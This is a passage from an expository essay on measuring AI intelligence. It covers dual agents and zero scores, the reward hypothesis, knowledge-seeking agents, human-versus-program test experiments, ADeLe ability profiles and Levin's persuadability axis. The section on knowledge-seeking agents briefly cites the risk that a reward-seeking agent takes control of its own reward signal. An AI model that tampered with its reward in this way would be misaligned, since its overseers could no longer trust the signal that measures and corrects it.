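π̄(a | h) = π(a | h̄).

An environment also has a dual, which behaves the same way but gives the opposite rewards. If an agent earns 0.6 in some environment, the agent's dual earns −0.6 in the environment's dual. The two reversals cancel out, so the actions and observations are the same and only the signs of the rewards differ.

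Alexander and Hutter call a reference machine symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its dual, and therefore the same weight. Nearly any machine can be made symmetric by starting each program with a keyword, POS or NEG, that sets whether its rewards are reversed. Legg and Veness had already done this in the AIQ test.

On a symmetric machine, the dual's score is minus the original's:

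Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π).

This follows because the sum gives each environment and its dual equal weight, and π̄ loses in the dual whatever reward π earns in the original environment.

An agent that ignores rewards acts the same way after h as after h̄, so it is its own dual. Its score must therefore equal its own negative, so it is zero.

### A chess program that scores zero

Suppose an environment is a match of 100 chess games, with a reward of 0.01 for each win and −0.01 for each loss. A program that ignores reward wins 90 games and loses 10, for a total of 0.80. In the dual environment, the opponent plays as before, but the reward is −0.01 for each win and 0.01 for each loss. The program still wins 90 games, so its total is −0.80.

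A second program plays chess equally well but learns from its rewards. In the dual environment, it wins nine of the first ten games, learns that winning lowers its total reward, and loses the other 90 on purpose. It earns −0.09 + 0.01 + 0.90 = 0.82.

| Program | Ordinary match | Rewards reversed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores reward | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Learns from reward | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.62 |

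Symmetry also weakens Hibbard's trick of giving chess half the total weight. A symmetric version of the machine divides that weight between chess and reversed chess, so a chess program that ignores reward gets nothing. However, a program that can play only these two games, and uses its reward to tell which one it is playing, still scores near the top. Symmetry is a reasonable requirement, but it leaves most of the choice of reference machine open.

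An agent can score zero even if it can learn. For example, the agent in the Two Coins Game that learned from the coins but ignored the money would score zero.

Some agents that do respond to reward also score zero. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) call an agent self-dual if swapping rewards and punishments never changes its actions. One example is an agent that repeats whichever action led to the largest reward or punishment. Another tosses a coin at the start and then acts either as AIXI or as AIXI's dual. It does extremely well or extremely badly, so its average score is zero.

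The zero-score theorem seriously weakens the claim that universal intelligence measures intelligence in general. A high score is still good evidence of ability, since an agent can hardly get one on a sensible machine without learning which actions bring reward in many environments. But a low score is poor evidence that ability is missing, because a grandmaster who ignores the reward and a program that does nothing both score zero. The score can still be used to measure how trainable an agent is by reward, since neither the grandmaster nor the program can be trained that way.

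### Negative intelligence

If one agent scores 0.3, its dual scores −0.3. Alexander and Hutter think this makes sense if intelligence means performance, because an agent that reliably collects punishments performs badly.

But collecting punishments reliably takes skill, and Leike and Hutter point out that a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one. AIXI's "twin sister", which works like AIXI except that it minimises reward, gets the lowest score. The minus sign matters little, because scores can also be put on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, a symmetric choice of weights can give an agent that acts at random a score of 1/2, and the twin sister is then as far below 1/2 as AIXI is above it.

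Alexander and Hutter compare such agents to someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false IQ test. A person who guesses on 20 questions has less than one chance in a million of getting them all wrong, so someone who does probably knows the answers and chose the wrong ones. The comparison suggests using the absolute value of the score, so that −0.3 counts as 0.3. Using the absolute value would also fit the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places little restriction on its goals.

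Alexander and Hutter consider both versions equally valid. The signed score measures performance, while the absolute value measures how consistently an agent pushes rewards to an extreme. This division is sensible, but the chess program still scores zero, because the absolute value of zero is zero. A tester could instead take the absolute value in each environment before adding. The chess program would then get credit for both matches, but an agent that always presses the same button would also get credit wherever that button won or lost.

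Someone who knew that an agent's score was negative could make the agent useful by reversing its rewards, but there may be no general way to find the sign of the score. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which no program can always find the sign, because such a program would also solve the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops, and no program can solve it. They leave open whether the sign is computable on any other symmetric machine.

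### The reward hypothesis

Even if an agent wants reward, the tester still has to express the task as a reward. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed in 2004 that this is always possible. His reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal.

McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that, under this definition, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI if reward can express every goal. In that case, a reward test could also, in principle, cover every goal an intelligent system might have.

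*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current situation and action and not on earlier events. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

A smaller example shows why. An agent walks back and forth between two rooms, each with buttons A and B. It has to settle on a different button for each room. Suppose the rewards for A and B are *a* and *b* in the left room, and *c* and *d* in the right room.

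| Left button | Right button | Acceptable? | Reward for one visit to each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes | *a* + *d* |
| B | A | Yes | *b* + *c* |
| A | A | No | *a* + *c* |
| B | B | No | *b* + *d* |

The two acceptable strategies together earn *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If the acceptable strategies earn the same amount, the unacceptable ones earn that amount on average, so they can't both earn less.

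Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable strategies in environments with only a few states and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of these sets. The proportion that could be expressed fell as the acceptable strategies became more different from one another. They also found an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. But a task that can be expressed in each of two environments may still need a different reward function in each.

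The two-room task is easy to express if the reward can depend on the previous action, because the tester can then reward the agent whenever it presses a different button from the last one. Legg and Hutter's alternation game works this way, and their environments can base rewards on the entire history. The result therefore limits tests that use Markov rewards but not the universal intelligence score. Abel and colleagues set aside history-based rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that such rewards may be too hard to learn from.

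### When a goal can be a reward

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance determines the history. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

1. **Completeness:** for any two options, the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
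2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

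If a goal meets these conditions, every history has a numerical utility, and the goal amounts to maximising expected utility. The reward for each step can then be the resulting change in utility, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.

A Markov reward requires a fifth condition. Let *u* be the utility of a history, *t* a single step, and *r*(*t*) the reward for that step. Then putting *t* before any history *h* must give

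*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*),

where γ(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on *t*. Adding the same first step to two histories can therefore shrink the difference between them but never reverse it. The two-room task requires a reversal. After A in the left room, B is better in the right room, but after B in the left room, A is better.

Some goals violate the first four conditions, so not even a history-based reward can express them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises goals that involve values nobody can compare or measure in a common unit. For example, a person may be unable to rank justice and mercy, yet not be indifferent between them.

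Goals with a limit on risk can violate independence. For example, a taxi company might want to earn as much as possible while keeping the chance of an accident on each trip at or below 1%.

| Plan | Expected fare | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | $20 | 2% |
| Slow route | $10 | 0.5% |
| Toss a coin: fast route or stay parked | $10 | 1% |
| Toss a coin: slow route or stay parked | $5 | 0.25% |

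The company prefers the slow route to the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. But if a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives or stays parked, both plans stay within the limit, and the company prefers the plan with the fast route. No reward can produce this reversal, because if the slow route has a higher expected reward than the fast one, the plan with the slow route still has a higher expected reward after the coin toss is added to both.

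*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives are also hard to express as a reward. An animal has to keep its temperature, water and energy within survivable limits, but does not need to maximise any of them. If a tester gave a reward of 1 for each day within the limits, an agent that maximises reward would keep trying to reduce the risk of leaving them, while an animal might turn to something else once the risk was low enough.

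A tester also can't reward unpredictability for its own sake. Alexander and colleagues show that if an agent picks one of two others at random and imitates it throughout, its expected reward is the weighted average of theirs. So an agent that tosses a coin once to choose between always going left and always going right can't earn more on average than the better of the two agents it imitates.

These examples show that a reward test can't cover every goal, even if rewards depend on the whole history. They don't make its results wrong for goals that reward can express. A tester can also measure the taxi company's income and accident rate separately, although the agent then needs some other way to learn what the company wants.

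### Rewards larger than any number

*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) objects to using ordinary numbers as rewards. If each reward in an endless series is at least 0.1 larger than the one before, the series eventually passes any number. The tester then has no number left for an outcome better than everything in the series.

The same problem can arise with punishments. Imagine an endless list of bad surgical procedures, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. Whatever finite penalty the tester gives for a death, some procedure on the list will need a larger one.

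Alexander uses a game to answer the natural suggestion of representing the patient's death with a very large number. In the game, a red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Since each of these rewards is infinite, the agent should keep pressing blue however long it has to wait for the next one.

If the tester replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent is eventually misled into switching to red. After press 1,048,576, the next payment is another 1,048,576 presses away, and pressing red that many times earns more than 1,000,000. The tester could make the blue payments grow, but Alexander replies that this amounts to working out the right actions in advance and building them into the reward, which is feasible only in very simple environments.

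The mathematics is right, but the practical problem is smaller than it sounds. If a test lasts 100,000 presses, a blue reward of 100,001 exceeds the total reward the red button could give. Infinite values also violate the continuity condition. A surgeon who gave death an infinite penalty would refuse any operation with even a tiny risk of killing the patient, however much it might help. These examples therefore do not fully support Alexander's conclusion that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to general AI.

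Alexander suggests that a tester could instead tell the agent which of two outcomes is better, without giving either a number, or use a number system that includes infinite quantities. Alexander considers the surreal numbers the most promising of these systems but hesitates to call them practical.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Some researchers have designed ideal agents that don't pursue reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous and proposed an agent that needs no teacher to reward it. Its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

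In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau gives two advantages of making knowledge an agent's goal. An agent designed to seek reward may take control of the reward signal, like rats that stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains, but a knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by faking observations, because it can already predict them. It also avoids the usual conflict between exploring and using what it has learned, since exploring is its goal.

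The first version of the knowledge-seeking agent looked for observations it could not predict, so it could get stuck watching random noise. Orseau says it might stare at a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, describes a later version that looks for information about its environment.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose an agent considers two environments equally likely. In one, pressing a button turns on a light, and in the other it doesn't. Both also contain a television that shows a black or white dot at random.

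| Action | Surprise | Information about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| First press of the button | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Later presses | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each look at the television | 1 bit | 0 bits |

After one press, the agent knows which environment it is in. The early version then watches the television, which still surprises it. The later version gains nothing from the television, because the dots are equally likely in both environments. In a richer world, it would investigate something else. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that the later version learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

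Such an agent can still score zero on a reward test. It uses rewards only as evidence about its environment, and a punishment can be just as informative as a reward. If its starting weights treat every environment and its dual equally, reversing the rewards does not change its exploration preferences. If it also breaks ties in the same way, it is self-dual. It then scores zero on a symmetric machine, the same as an agent that does nothing, even if it understands its environment extremely well.

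### Utility functions in place of reward

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a much wider range of goals. Their version uses a utility function that assigns a value to each history of actions and observations, so the environment no longer needs to provide rewards. They say that this framework includes Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents.

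The utility function has to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference. Without this condition, there may be no best strategy. Suppose an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/*t* at step *t*, so 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step always increases the prize, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

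The designer also has to decide how to value a history that stops partway. Wyeth and Hutter consider treating the stop as the agent's death, which requires assigning a utility to unfinished histories. Alternatively, the agent can treat the missing part as completely unknown and assume the worst.

This work shows that an ideal agent doesn't need a reward signal, but a tester still has to know an agent's utility function to judge how well it is doing. A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggests avoiding this requirement by averaging an agent's score over all utility functions, with more weight on simpler ones. However, every utility function has an opposite that reverses all its values. If the two have equal weight and the agent can't tell which one is being used, it behaves the same way under both, so the two scores cancel out and every agent's average is zero.

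If the tester instead judged each agent by whichever goal its behaviour serves best, even an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that any fixed rule for choosing actions is the best strategy for some reward, such as one that gives 1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it.

A tester therefore needs independent evidence of what a system is trying to do. For the chess program, this evidence could come from its code or its games against many opponents. The tester could then rate how well the program plays chess, but that rating would not place it on a general scale of intelligence.

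## Twenty people and a simple learning program on the same test

Legg and Hutter thought that only experiments could show where people would rank on their scale. Such an experiment needs a test that both people and programs can take. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) planned a test for any system, whether a person, an ape or a program, regardless of its speed or intelligence. They called it an "anytime" test because testers could stop it at any moment and still get a score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

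### A test that can stop at any time

If every action in an environment earns the same reward, every agent gets the same score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments to be reward-sensitive, meaning that whatever the agent has done so far, at least two courses of action must still lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. An agent may go through a door and never get back, but its actions beyond the door must still affect its reward. Draughts fails this requirement because a player can reach a position where every move loses. A tester could fix this by scoring a loss after 45 moves higher than a loss after 25. The requirement also excludes the "hell" where the reward is zero forever, which Leike and Hutter later used to make AIXI behave badly.

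Environments must also be balanced, which means that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random averages zero in the long run. Otherwise, an agent might score high only because rewards are easy to get in that environment. Legg and Veness adopted this zero baseline for AIQ.

In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, an agent faces three cells, each with a button. One cell holds a white ball, one holds a black ball, and one is empty. Pressing the button for the white ball earns 1, the black ball −1, and the empty cell 0. The balls appear in one of four equally likely arrangements.

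| Agent | Empty, white, black | Empty, black, white | White, empty, black | White, black, empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always presses middle | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Always presses right | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Presses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses the white ball's button | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A negative reward does not have to hurt an animal. An ape could get two pieces of fruit for a high reward, one for a medium reward and none for a low one.

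The test starts with the simplest environments and a time limit of a microsecond. In each round, the agent enters a new environment and acts until the time runs out. An average reward of 0.4 makes the next environment 20% more complex, and an average of −0.4 makes it 20% less complex. The time limit grows by half each round. The agent's score is its average reward over all the environments so far.

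An agent might try to cheat by doing well in easy environments and then failing slightly, so that the test never gets hard. But a slight failure reduces the complexity only slightly, so the agent has to accept large losses to get back to the easy environments, and these lower its score.

Speed strongly affects scores in this version. The first 34 rounds take about two seconds in total, so a person has no time to act and gets zero in each. If a person needs four seconds for each action, a 20-minute test fits 49 rounds, and the person can act in only the last 11. Even perfect play would then score about 0.22, while a fast program could get close to 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that slow agents would get many zeros at first, and noted that speed matters less in a longer test. They also described a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time.

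### The experiment

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning. This version did not adapt to the agent and ignored its speed.

Each exercise used a space of 3 to 9 cells. Random links determined which cells an agent could move to next, and it could always stay where it was. Two figures, called Good and Evil, moved at the same time as the agent. Good left a reward in the cell it entered and Evil left a punishment, and the agent collected whatever was in its own cell. Both figures followed the same repeating sequence of moves, but started from different cells. To do well, an agent had to find out which figure was Good, learn its route and enter each cell at the same time as Good.

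The designers avoided an ordinary grid. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, a later account of the project, that a grid would favour people and many other animals, which have an inborn ability to navigate such spaces. It would also favour programs with built-in routines for calculating distances.

The human participants were 20 PhD students and staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. They saw the cells as coloured squares and the figures as neutral symbols, because a symbol like a skull and crossbones would have revealed which figure was Evil. A green circle with an upward arrow meant a reward, and a red circle with a downward arrow meant a punishment. Each person did seven exercises, each with a different number of cells, for a total of 350 steps. Q-learning took the same 20 tests. It received the same information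 as the people but kept nothing it had learned from one exercise to the next.

The people earned an average reward of 0.237 and the program earned 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = .506). The number of cells made no significant difference either.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also estimated the complexity of each pattern of moves by compressing it with a standard program and measuring the length of the result. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −.257 for people and −.444 for Q-learning. Complexity therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% of the variation in Q-learning's.

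| Cells | Steps | Correlation for people | Correlation for Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | −.474 | −.612 |
| 4 | 30 | −.134 | −.538 |
| 5 | 40 | −.367 | −.526 |
| 6 | 50 | −.515 | −.403 |
| 7 | 60 | −.282 | −.442 |
| 8 | 70 | −.189 | −.387 |
| 9 | 80 | −.146 | −.465 |

The correlation was significant in every row for Q-learning, but for people it was significant only with 3 and 6 cells. The complexity measure therefore roughly predicted what each kind of agent would find hard. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test had failed to put people and machines on the same scale. They argued that a test may work for people and for machines separately and still be useless for comparing them.

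This conclusion assumes, on grounds outside the test, that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning. Q-learning only fills in a table and can do almost nothing else that the participants can do, so it would be hard to defend using the result to conclude that the two are about equally intelligent. It is more reasonable to conclude that they are about equally good at learning short, arbitrary patterns from rewards. However, if testers keep revising a test until people win, they can't use it to discover where people rank. Goldman-Rakic and Preuss made a similar objection to revising animal tests until the failing species passes.

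### Why the people did no better

The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for the program. The experiment could have missed a small human advantage but not a large one, so the small sample is not a good explanation for the result.

The program had an advantage in preparation. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tuned its two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. That makes four billion steps in similar environments, while each person had 350 steps in all. But only the best combination of settings was carried into the test, with no information about any particular space. The tuning sessions were also far longer than the test exercises, so the chosen settings may not have been the best ones for the test. Tuning probably raised the program's score, but nobody measured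 by how much.

People could carry very little over from one exercise to the next, because each had a new map and a new pattern. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave this as a reason for the result, since people are supposed to be better than simple programs at reusing what they learn. They also noted that the spaces were small, contained no random noise, and had no other agents that reacted to the player. Q-learning could therefore list the possible situations in its table and make some progress.

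Legg and Veness suspected that people did no better because the environments had a "simple random pattern structure", which suits algorithms better than people. This explanation is the most convincing, and it fits the decision to avoid a grid. People know a lot about solid objects, distances and other people's intentions, but none of it helps them follow a random sequence through randomly linked cells. The designers had removed most of what people are good at by trying to be fair to every system. Legg and Veness also objected that the test departed too far from universal intelligence, because it drew its environments from one small family instead of from all possible programs.

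Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought a longer test might increase Q-learning's lead over the people, because Q-learning needs many steps to learn. They wanted environments that reward building on earlier knowledge and dealing with other agents.

### Adding other agents

*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) reports a companion experiment comparing Q-learning with agents that don't learn. One, a "trivial follower", moves to Good's cell when that cell is adjacent and otherwise moves at random while avoiding Evil. Another, an "oracle", knows where Good will go next. In one space with eight cells, the follower averaged almost 0.5 over 10,000 steps, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. Across many environments, only Q-learning's reward clearly fell as complexity increased. The follower ignores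 rewards but still does fairly well because its designers told it which figure is Good.

In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) then put several agents in the same nine-cell space. Agents that shared a cell had to split its reward. The six competitors were a random agent, the follower, the oracle, Q-learning and two similar learning programs, SARSA and QV-learning.

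When each agent played alone, the three learning programs came close to the follower's score of just over 0.5 after 10,000 steps. When all six played together, the learning programs did no better than the random agent. Removing the oracle and the follower hardly helped, and they still averaged less than 0.02. They improved only when the random agent was removed too. After 100,000 steps, Q-learning and SARSA were close to 0.2 and QV-learning was at about 0.1.

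The main problem was the size of their tables. With one player, Good and Evil, there are at most 648 arrangements of figures in nine cells. Adding five players raises the maximum to about 38 million, so a program that treats each arrangement as a separate situation almost never sees the same one twice. Even a competitor that moves at random therefore makes the task much harder.

Cooperation was difficult for a different reason, which was that every agent received the average of the group's rewards, so a program could hardly tell whether its own action or another agent's had earned them.

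Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guessed that people would still manage with other agents present, and that the test would then show the real difference between people and these programs, but they did not test any people. Adding agents also shifted the test's zero point. The random agent now averaged slightly less than zero, because the others took most of the rewards and left it the punishments.

An agent's score in such a test depends on the other agents in it, just as a chess result depends on the opponent. The tester can't know how hard the test is without first knowing how intelligent those other agents are, which is what the test was supposed to measure. Hernández-Orallo and others proposed starting with very simple agents, keeping those that do best, and testing the next generation alongside them, so that the competition would get harder step by step.

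### Children and programs in a virtual arena

A later comparison used tasks from research on animals instead of random patterns. The Animal-AI environment is a three-dimensional arena with walls, ramps, boxes and coloured fruit. Green and yellow fruit earn points, while red fruit and red patches of floor end the task in failure. The score also falls over time. In a 2019 competition, developers knew which objects would appear but did not see the 300 tasks, which included mazes, detours around barriers and simple uses of tools.

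In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris and colleagues chose 40 of these tasks, four from each of ten difficulty levels. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from the competition, most of which were trained by reinforcement learning. They excluded any child or program that failed too many of the four easiest tasks. A score of 1 meant the maximum possible points.

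The children averaged 0.605 and the programs 0.341. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, which tested simple navigation and choices between foods. The children did significantly better on each of the other eight levels. The two best programs kept running into a transparent barrier with food behind it, much like an animal that fails the cylinder task. Neither group did well on the tool tasks, although at least six children solved each of the 40 tasks.

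The comparison was uneven, though its result seems to put people and machines in the expected order. The children watched a video that explained the rules, and they could learn from one task to the next, which the programs could not. They also had twice as long for each task, because five adults in a pilot study had failed several tasks within the programs' time limits. But the programs had direct access to their speed, while the children had to read it from a display. This may explain why the two best programs beat the average child on some tasks in which the view went dark at intervals.

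The children's scores also raise a doubt about what the test measured. In the main analysis, no age group did significantly better than another, though one would expect ten-year-olds to solve problems better than six-year-olds. The groups were small, with 7 to 16 children each, but the children's results were related to their experience with video games, so skill with the controls probably affected the scores.

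Animal-AI favored agents that understand solid objects and ordinary space, an advantage that the 2011 test removed. The two experiments used different programs and participants, but together they suggest that whether people outperform programs depends largely on the choice of environments. The Animal-AI programs date from 2019, so they are a poor guide to current AI. *AI GameStore* (2026) compares people with newer models on 100 games.

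### From one score to a profile

The two best programs in the Animal-AI study, ironbar and Trrrrr, had almost the same total score, and both did better than about 22% of the children. But they succeeded at different tasks, which the total score doesn't show. Only ironbar did well on a task where an agent had to wait for better food before taking the food already available, and only Trrrrr did well on another task that required waiting. Voudouris and colleagues suspected that neither program had a general ability to wait, and that details of each task explained the results.

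In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a single score and said they did not intend to define intelligence as a "tuple of values" for different factors. Hernández-Orallo's later work moved away from this position. For example, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, which he wrote with Loe and others, treats how general a system is as separate from how capable it is.

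The latest form of this work gives each system a profile of abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), including Hernández-Orallo, first appeared in 2025 and was later published in *Nature*. Their method, ADeLe, rates how much each question requires abilities, such as reasoning, and knowledge of particular fields. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the method uses 18 scales and covers 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

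*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives a rule of thumb for reading the results. A model that scores 4 for reasoning should correctly answer about half of the questions with a reasoning demand of 4, provided that their other demands are no higher than 4. It may still get a question wrong that needs little reasoning but a lot of specialist knowledge.

Suppose one model scores 4 for reasoning and 2 for knowledge, while another scores 2 for reasoning and 4 for knowledge. These profiles can help predict which model will do better on a new task, though they don't rank one above the other. The average couldn't help with that prediction because it is 3 for both models.

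An ADeLe score is measured against the demands of the questions, whereas an IQ score is measured against a group of test-takers. Adding other models to the comparison therefore doesn't change a model's score. The scales have no fixed maximum, but the hardest questions so far have a demand of 5, so any higher score is an extrapolation.

ADeLe leaves out part of the 2010 plan. It tests language models with written questions, so an ape could not take it, and it uses no reward signal. A wrong answer might show that the model lacks an ability, but the test doesn't measure how readily the model would learn from correction.

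Comparisons with people remain difficult, partly because researchers often test an unrepresentative group, such as the staff and students of a university department. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose calibrating questions against the world population.

A profile can also change when a model gets tools. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the method to jobs and warns that its profiles describe models on their own, not the systems that companies build around them. For example, a model may have a weak grasp of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Software that keeps track of things in the background can make up for this, so the model's profile would underestimate what the whole system can do.

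## Levin's scale of how a system can be influenced

Most of the tests so far give a system tasks and score how well it does. Michael Levin, who studies how bodies grow and repair themselves, asks instead what someone would have to do to change the system's behaviour. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) arranges the possible answers along an "axis of persuadability", which runs from physical rewiring, through reward and punishment, to rational argument. A system that ignores reward still has a place on this scale, even though it scores zero on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric measure.

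### Four ways to change a room's temperature

Levin marks four points on the axis. A mechanical clock can't be rewarded or persuaded, so the only way to change its behavior is to alter its parts. A thermostat acts to reach a stored target, called a setpoint, and changing the setpoint changes what it does. An animal learns from reward and punishment. A person can change plans, or even values, after hearing a good argument.

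Suppose someone wants a room kept at 18°C instead of 20°C. The table shows what they would have to do for each of four things that might control the heater.

| What controls the heater | What the householder does | What the householder needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A clockwork timer | Replaces a gear | How the gears work, the heater's power, how fast the room loses heat, and the weather |
| A thermostat | Turns the dial to 18 | Where the dial is and how to read it |
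| A dog that can press the heater's switch | Gives it treats for switching the heater on below 18°C and off above | What the dog likes, and the room's temperature |
| A person | Explains that fuel is expensive and 18°C is warm enough | The person's language and something about what the person cares about |

The timer runs the heater for a fixed fraction of each hour, so the householder has to work out the right fraction in advance, and a cold week will still spoil the result. The thermostat adjusts to the weather by itself. With the dog, the householder doesn't have to find out where the target is stored, because the dog changes its own habits in response to the treats. The person may do things the householder never thought of, such as closing a door.

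At each step, the householder needs to know less about the mechanism because the system does more itself. But it is less clear that the householder needs less knowledge overall. Arguing with someone requires a shared language and some idea of what would convince them, whereas turning a dial requires almost no knowledge. Training the dog also takes much longer than resetting the thermostat. Levin's claim is most convincing when limited to knowledge of a system's inner workings.

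### Finding the method that works best

Levin thinks experimenters have to find a system's place on the axis by trying different methods and seeing which gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. In his view, neither the system's material nor its origin determines its place.

One of Levin's examples is teaching a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. A scientist could try to read the signals from the bird's eyes, work out which video it was watching, and stimulate the right neurons to make it walk to a button and peck. Levin doubts that anyone will manage this in our lifetimes. A trainer can teach the bird by rewarding it with grain, without knowing anything about neurons. People trained animals this way for thousands of years before they knew how brains worked.

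Experimenters can place a system too far along the axis in either direction. Attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat predicts its behaviour no better than knowing its setpoint does. Similarly, there is no need to say that a thermos flask "knows" whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because ordinary thermodynamics explains everything it does. The opposite error would be to treat a live mouse at the top of a hill as a purely mechanical object, since Newton's laws alone won't predict where it will go.

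Many biologists follow Morgan's Canon, a rule against explaining behaviour by higher mental abilities when simpler ones would do. Levin objects that the rule guards only against overestimating a system's abilities. Overlooking a system's ability to learn also does harm, because researchers then never try to train it.

In *Mind Everywhere*, a later defence of the approach, Levin and Resnik (2026) suggest comparing the information and effort put into an intervention with its results. They cite an experiment in which a 24-hour treatment led a frog to regrow a leg over a year and a half, without anyone having to direct the individual cells.

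However, a large result from a small effort is weak evidence of intelligence. Pressing one button makes a washing machine fill, heat and spin for an hour, but the machine only runs a fixed program. Levin and Resnik follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach a goal by different means. To test for this ability, an experimenter would have to block the system's usual route to a goal and see whether it finds another.

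The comparison also requires a way to combine different advantages and disadvantages. If one method gives precise control after a year of study and another gives rough control after a day, the better choice depends on how much the experimenter values precision and time. Levin gives no formula for this. *From reinforcement learning to agency* (Seifert, Sealander and colleagues, 2023), which Levin co-wrote, describes the framework as "largely qualitative".

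### Dennett's intentional stance

Levin calls the approach a variant of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. To predict a chess computer's moves, an observer could take the physical stance and calculate how electricity will flow through its circuits. The design stance is easier, because the observer assumes that the computer works as designed and predicts its moves from its program. With the intentional stance, even an observer who knows nothing about computers can assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and so expect it to make a good move.

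Dennett thought that attributing beliefs and goals to a system is justified when it helps predict and explain the system's behavior. The system doesn't need any extra ingredient. In the interview *Cognition all the way down* (Challenger and Levin, 2023), he applied this reasoning to cells. He argued that biologists can make sense of groups of cells by treating them as agents that signal to and learn from each other, much as people understand one another by attributing thoughts and wishes.

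Dennett and Levin had already written an essay together in 2020. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2020), they wanted "a continuum of how much agency any system has" to replace the idea that people have real goals while everything else only behaves as if it had them.

Levin's version adds control to prediction, and the two can favour different methods. The intentional stance works very well for predicting a strong chess program's moves. But someone who wants the program to start losing can't argue it into doing so, and can't train it if it ignores reward. They have to change its code or settings. The program therefore belongs near the person on the scale when judged by prediction, but near the clock or the thermostat when judged by control. Levin's test is based on the best combination of prediction and control, but doesn't specify where to put a system when the two lead to different placements.

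### A continuum or four kinds?

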